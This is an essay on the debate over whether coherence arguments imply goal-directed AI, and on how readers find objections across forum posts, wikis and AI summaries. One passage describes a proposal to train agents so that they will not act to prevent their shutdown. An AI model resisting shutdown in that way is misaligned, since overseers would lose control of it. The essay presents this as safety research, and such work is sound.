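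Rohin Shah disputed that further step in 2018, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. He accepted that an agent which does not maximise expected utility must be following a dominated strategy, but pointed out that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches gets the highest possible score under a utility function that gives it one point whenever it does what it was going to do anyway. So knowing only that an AI maximises some utility function does not tell us whether it has goals in any ordinary sense. Shah agreed that people might well build AI with goals, but said this was a claim about people and had to be argued separately.

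A co-author of an earlier paper that used the same construction found a small gap in Shah's post. Suppose the robot could run for ten steps, but its third twitch will break it. If it always twitches, it earns three points. If it skips the third twitch and survives, it earns nine, so always twitching no longer gives the best score. The co-author's reply led to a fix in which the robot earns nothing from the first time it fails to twitch, so skipping the third twitch earns only two points. Shah agreed and said he had assumed a robot that runs forever. The fix is in the comments, but the post still gives the original version.

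Katja Grace replied in March 2021 with *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, where she argued that the arguments can make goals more likely without proving that an AI must have them. An agent that keeps losing things it values is under pressure to become more consistent, and she thought this pressure would tend to push AI towards pursuing goals. The verb in Shah's title was originally "imply" and is now "entail", which fits his post better after Grace's reply because he was denying only that goals follow logically.

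Grace began by warning that she had not read everything on the subject, even within the LessWrong community. She named Shah, "and probably others", as having argued against the old view. The most upvoted comment under the LessWrong copy of her post, by Richard Ngo, said that the missing piece was an account of what it would mean for a real agent to be a coherent maximiser, not a better estimate of how likely AI was to become one.

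### The theorem nobody had looked up

Shah and Grace had both accepted that theorems link dominated strategies to expected utility. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who posts as EJT, read the theorems and reported in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that none of them shows this. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent maximises expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, and it does not involve dominated strategies. The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky had called the real argument, does involve them, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete.

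Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. In Thornley's example of incomplete preferences, someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may prefer neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it, but it may well not. Thornley calls this lack of preference without indifference a preferential gap.

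The gap seems to make the person exploitable. They could trade the egg and the dollar for the album, then trade the album for the egg alone. Neither trade goes against their preferences, but they have lost a dollar. Thornley proposes that the person never choose something worse than an option they have already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, they would then refuse the egg alone. Thornley shows that if an agent knows in advance which trades are coming and can plan ahead, this rule protects it from every trap of this kind and never makes it act against a preference. Such an agent follows no dominated strategy, yet it does not maximise expected utility.

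In hindsight, there was a hint of the problem in a footnote near the end of Yudkowsky's essay, where he admitted that its demonstrations were only intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist. He still assured readers that professional versions were available, and for years very few of those readers seem to have checked.

### Answers in four or five places

Thornley's post drew 136 comments on LessWrong. One critic said that the title was wrong, pointing out that Arrow's theorem about voting also rests on assumptions that may not hold, yet nobody would write a post called "There are no voting impossibility theorems". Thornley replied that he was using the words as earlier authors had. He then stated his target more exactly than the post does, saying he denied that every agent that fails to maximise expected utility will pursue a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation.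 He apologised for not making this clear in the post.

A better objection was that an agent following Thornley's rule has to remember what it turned down, so after enough choices its behaviour may look just like that of an agent with complete preferences. Thornley called this a great point and said it was his next project. In a later exchange he answered that nobody can predict an agent's behaviour without first saying what its preferences are about. An agent that keeps paying to trade vanilla for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla is wasting money if it cares about flavours, but it may be getting exactly what it wants if it cares about sequences of trades.

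The EA Forum copy of *There are no coherence theorems* has its own comment thread. Some comments appear in both threads because several people pasted replies from one site into the other by hand, but anyone who reads only one thread can't be sure of having seen every answer.

Other answers appeared as separate posts. In June 2023 John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that an agent with gaps in its preferences could often do better by committing in advance to a rule that fills them. They then published *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), about an agent in a fully predictable world that cares only about the world's state at some final time. That restriction avoids Shah's objection, because a robot cannot gain utility merely by twitching. But it does so by assuming that the agent cares about outcomes, which Shah had asked people to argue for.

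Philosophers were working on the same problem in journals. When Thornley emailed Adam Bales to ask for comments on a draft, Bales sent back his own draft paper on coherence arguments. Neither could have found the other's work by searching a forum. Bales's paper appeared in *Philosophical Studies*, and one of the editors of the special issue shared it on LessWrong in *[Linkpost] Will AI avoid exploitation?*. Bales concludes that the simple argument from avoiding exploitation to expected utility fails, but that the way it fails helps people model advanced AI.

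Citations in papers show who took part in such a dispute more reliably than what each person argued. *Absolutist AI* (2023) cites Yudkowsky, Shah and Grace together for the claim that advanced agents will face pressure to maximise. The citation is partly fair, since Shah did accept the theorems, but it doesn't show that he wrote his post to dispute the conclusion people drew from them. The paper then cites Thornley for the view that the matter is contentious. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) still referred to long-standing "coherence theorems", a name Thornley objected to, 20 months after his post. But it correctly described them as results that hold if preferences satisfy certain axioms, and it listed incomplete preferences as a difficulty.

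The most useful single text for a newcomer is probably *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which collects the main objections in one section. It cites a formal version of Thornley's defence by Petersen, adds that exact maximisation takes more computation than it is worth, and repeats Shah's point that we can infer little about what an AI will want from coherence alone. But it is a long paper on a wider subject, so someone searching for coherence arguments could easily miss it.

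A reader who got through all of this could state the argument much better than anyone did in 2017:

1. The AI cares about how the world turns out, and not only about its own actions or the path events take.
2. Its preferences have no gaps, or something will push it to close them.
3. It is capable enough to avoid dominated strategies.
4. So it will behave roughly like a maximiser of expected utility over outcomes.

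Shah's post shows why the argument needs its first premise, and Thornley's shows why it needs the second. Even the conclusion leaves open which outcomes the AI would favour. Nobody seems to have published a version of the argument like this one that both sides use.

People are still arguing about the first premise under Shah's post. A recent commenter called his objection bad because training that rewards results would soon remove any preference for going in circles. Someone replied that this was a good argument for the first premise, and that Shah had only said such an argument was needed. In May 2026 another author repeated the point about preferences over actions in a new post, which linked to Shah's and had 8 points.

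Thornley has also turned his idea into a proposal for building safer AI. In posts from 2024 and 2025, he suggests training agents to have preferential gaps between futures in which they run for different lengths of time, so that they will not give anything up to prevent a shutdown. Someone who knew only the 2017 essay would have little reason to think such an agent possible.

### Counting links and words

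A simple way to test how easily readers can find the current state of an argument is to start from the best-known text and count the links and words they must go through to reach the strongest objection and the author's latest view. Which objection is strongest is a matter of judgement. For the coherence argument, it is arguably Thornley's, because it attacks a premise that the earlier critics had accepted.

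The further reading list in Yudkowsky's essay includes no critics. An older post links to later ones only if its author edits it or the software adds the links. GreaterWrong, an alternative way to read LessWrong, lists about 140 later posts and comments that link to the essay. They are ordered by score, so Carlsmith's "On green", which is mostly about people's attitude to nature, is third, while Thornley's post is twelfth.

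The list leaves out two of the four main texts. Shah's post is older than the May 2019 LessWrong copy of the essay, so sorting the two by date puts the objection before the essay. Grace's post does not link to the essay, but it does appear under Shah's post, in sixteenth place.

Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI is on the preprint site arXiv, with an abstract of fewer than 300 words. The table compares the two starting points.

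| | Yudkowsky's essay | Carlsmith's report |
|---|---|---|
| Critics named where the reader starts | none | none in the abstract |
| Route to a strong objection | one link, from a list of about 140 | a search for the published reviews, then a choice among twelve |
| Reading needed to reach the end of it | about 10,500 words | the abstract and one review |
| Route to the author's later view | one link, to a long debate from 2021 | no links, because the abstract gives it |

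The report makes its author's view much easier to find. Anyone who opens the page can find Carlsmith's revised estimate in about a minute and see from its date, May 2022, that it is now over four years old. Yudkowsky's later remarks on his essay are deep in his debate with Ngo, where he said that the essay had not been enough to teach people what he meant.

The forum does somewhat better on objections because its software automatically adds to the list whenever somebody writes a new post with a link, while a report's abstract stays the same until the author changes it. Carlsmith's full report discusses one of the most important objections to it, the danger of multiplying many premises, but only a long way into the document.

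Shah's post is a worse guide than either to its author's later view. In the discussion of the post, he wrote that he had become more inclined to expect powerful AI to have goals, because he now thought the leading training method was more likely to produce such AI. Elsewhere he granted that maximising expected utility is a real constraint if one also specifies how a system would behave in situations that never arise, though he did not think this rescued the argument for AI risk. Someone who reads only the post will underestimate how much he came to expect powerful AI to have goals.

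### Tags, wikis and distillations

In May 2026, LessWrong's tag page for this subject, *Coherence Arguments*, contained only the sentence "This page is a stub" and a list of posts in order of relevance. Yudkowsky's essay came first, Thornley's post second, Shah's fifth and Grace's eighth. The objection is therefore easy to find, two links from the essay. But the list does not show that Shah was answering an argument like Yudkowsky's, that Grace was answering Shah, or that Thornley rejected something the other three had accepted. A lawyer's index would mark each of these relations with a word or two.

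Two other groups had started a proper overview. AI Impacts, the research project where Grace published her reply, put up a summary page in April 2021 titled *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* It sets out the argument, credits Shah with showing that coherence is compatible with any behaviour, and then discusses how coherent and incoherent agents differ. It is still marked as an initial page under review. Thornley later quoted it as one of the texts that repeat the mistake about theorems.

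The other was Arbital, a website that Yudkowsky and a small team hoped would explain difficult subjects better than Wikipedia does. Yudkowsky wrote his essay for it. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* is still available on a mirror of the site, with a notice that nobody has assessed its quality and a list of theorems marked as extremely incomplete. According to Arbital's founder, Alexei Andreev, the project changed direction more than once, from explaining mathematics to hosting discussion, and never attracted enough regular writers and readers.

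All three overviews stopped at an early stage, perhaps because one writer has to do all the work of saving readers time. The four main posts come to about 16,000 words and have 314 comments on LessWrong. If the average comment has 100 words, a newcomer would have to read about 47,000 words, which takes just over three hours. A distillation, which is a shorter and clearer restatement of existing work, might take 3,000 words and 12 minutes to read. If it took 60 hours to write, it would save more time than that after 21 people had read it. The writer would also have had to revise it after Thornley's post, after each of the main replies, and again in March 2026, when an essay against one of the other axioms, independence, reached 342 points.

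Commenters on that essay quickly showed how much its author had missed. At least four of them pointed to earlier work on decisions without the independence axiom, including a philosopher's book and a 2009 post by Wei Dai. Together they gave readers a decent bibliography that no one person's search had produced, but the next author to take up the subject can use it only if they know it is there.

A distillation also has to suit its readers. In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 machine learning researchers for their reactions to readings and talks on AI safety. The researchers tended to prefer material written for people in their own field to more general or philosophical introductions. The study is now mainly of historical interest, since most researchers have heard the case for AI risk many times. It also measured which texts people found compelling, and a compelling text may be out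 of date. But it suggests that one canonical summary would not have worked for everyone, which was also a problem for Arbital.

A shorter version by the original author, such as Carlsmith's shortened report, avoids some of these difficulties because the author knows what the argument was supposed to be. Authors are less reliable guides to the best objections, so readers looking for those are better served by something like the Alignment Journal's review summaries, which referees write.

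### Machine summaries

A current AI model can read the four posts and all their comments at once and write a 3,000-word summary in about a minute, for very little money. It can revise the summary whenever someone publishes a new reply. The number of links also matters less, because a reader can ask the model for the best objection to Yudkowsky's essay without having heard of Thornley.

The coherence argument is easy for a person or a machine to summarise wrongly. Shah's post begins by stating the theorems as fact, so a careless summary will put him on the wrong side, much as a bare citation does. Thornley's clearest statement of his claim is in a reply to a critic, and the repair to Shah's construction is in a comment. Some copies of forum posts omit the comments. The Nonlinear Library, for example, uses text-to-speech software to turn posts into podcasts. Its version of Wentworth and Lorell's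 theorem contains the post as first published.

Researchers have found a related weakness in AI summaries. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee reported in 2025 that when ten language models summarised scientific papers and abstracts, the summaries often made broader claims than the originals. In one comparison, the models' summaries were nearly five times as likely to overgeneralise as summaries by people. Those models are now well out of date, and current ones probably do better. This kind of error still matters here, because nearly all the progress in this argument came from narrowing a claim. For example, Shah believed that coherence does not entail goals, but a summary could broaden this to "AI will not have goals", which he did not believe.

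Even a low error rate adds up over a long summary. Suppose a summary makes 20 claims about who said what, and each has a 97% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 are right is

0.97²⁰ = 54%

So nearly half of such summaries contain at least one mistake, and the reader doesn't know which ones. If every claim comes with a quotation and a link, a reader might check each in two minutes and all of them in 40, which is far less than three hours. But checking the claims finds only mistakes in what the summary includes. Somebody has to know the thread or search it again to discover that the summary left out the best reply to Thornley.

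Computers can also do some of the checking. Shah's construction, Thornley's proof that his rule is safe, and Wentworth and Lorell's theorem are all mathematics, and a proof checker would have rejected the twitching robot example until someone specified what happens when the robot breaks. The premises on which people still disagree are whether a real AI will care about outcomes and whether gaps in its preferences would last, and no program can check these in the same way.

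Under LessWrong's old guideline on AI-assisted writing, an author who posted a 3,000-word machine summary would have had to spend at least an hour on it. That was a sensible minimum for a summary of this argument, because checking 20 quotations takes 40 minutes and the author also needs to look for omissions. Without a rule like this, quickly made summaries could make fragmentation worse. If ten people each post their own version, the next reader has ten more texts to compare, and the summaries may share a mistake if they all came from the same model.

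Language models can now summarize existing arguments quickly, which weakens one part of the case for long reports. Nobody needs to spend months collecting what other people have said, and a funder who pays for that alone is probably wasting money. A good report also commits its author to particular premises and probabilities. A model can draft those too, but it may give different probabilities when asked again, which leaves critics without a fixed position to attack.

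Most of the remaining work is checking, and the amount depends on who does it. If 1,000 readers each spend 40 minutes checking their own private summary, together they use about 670 hours. One competent person could check a shared summary in an afternoon, sign it, and correct it when someone finds an error. None of the unfinished pages at LessWrong, AI Impacts and Arbital had a person with that job, which is much smaller now than when their writers gave up.
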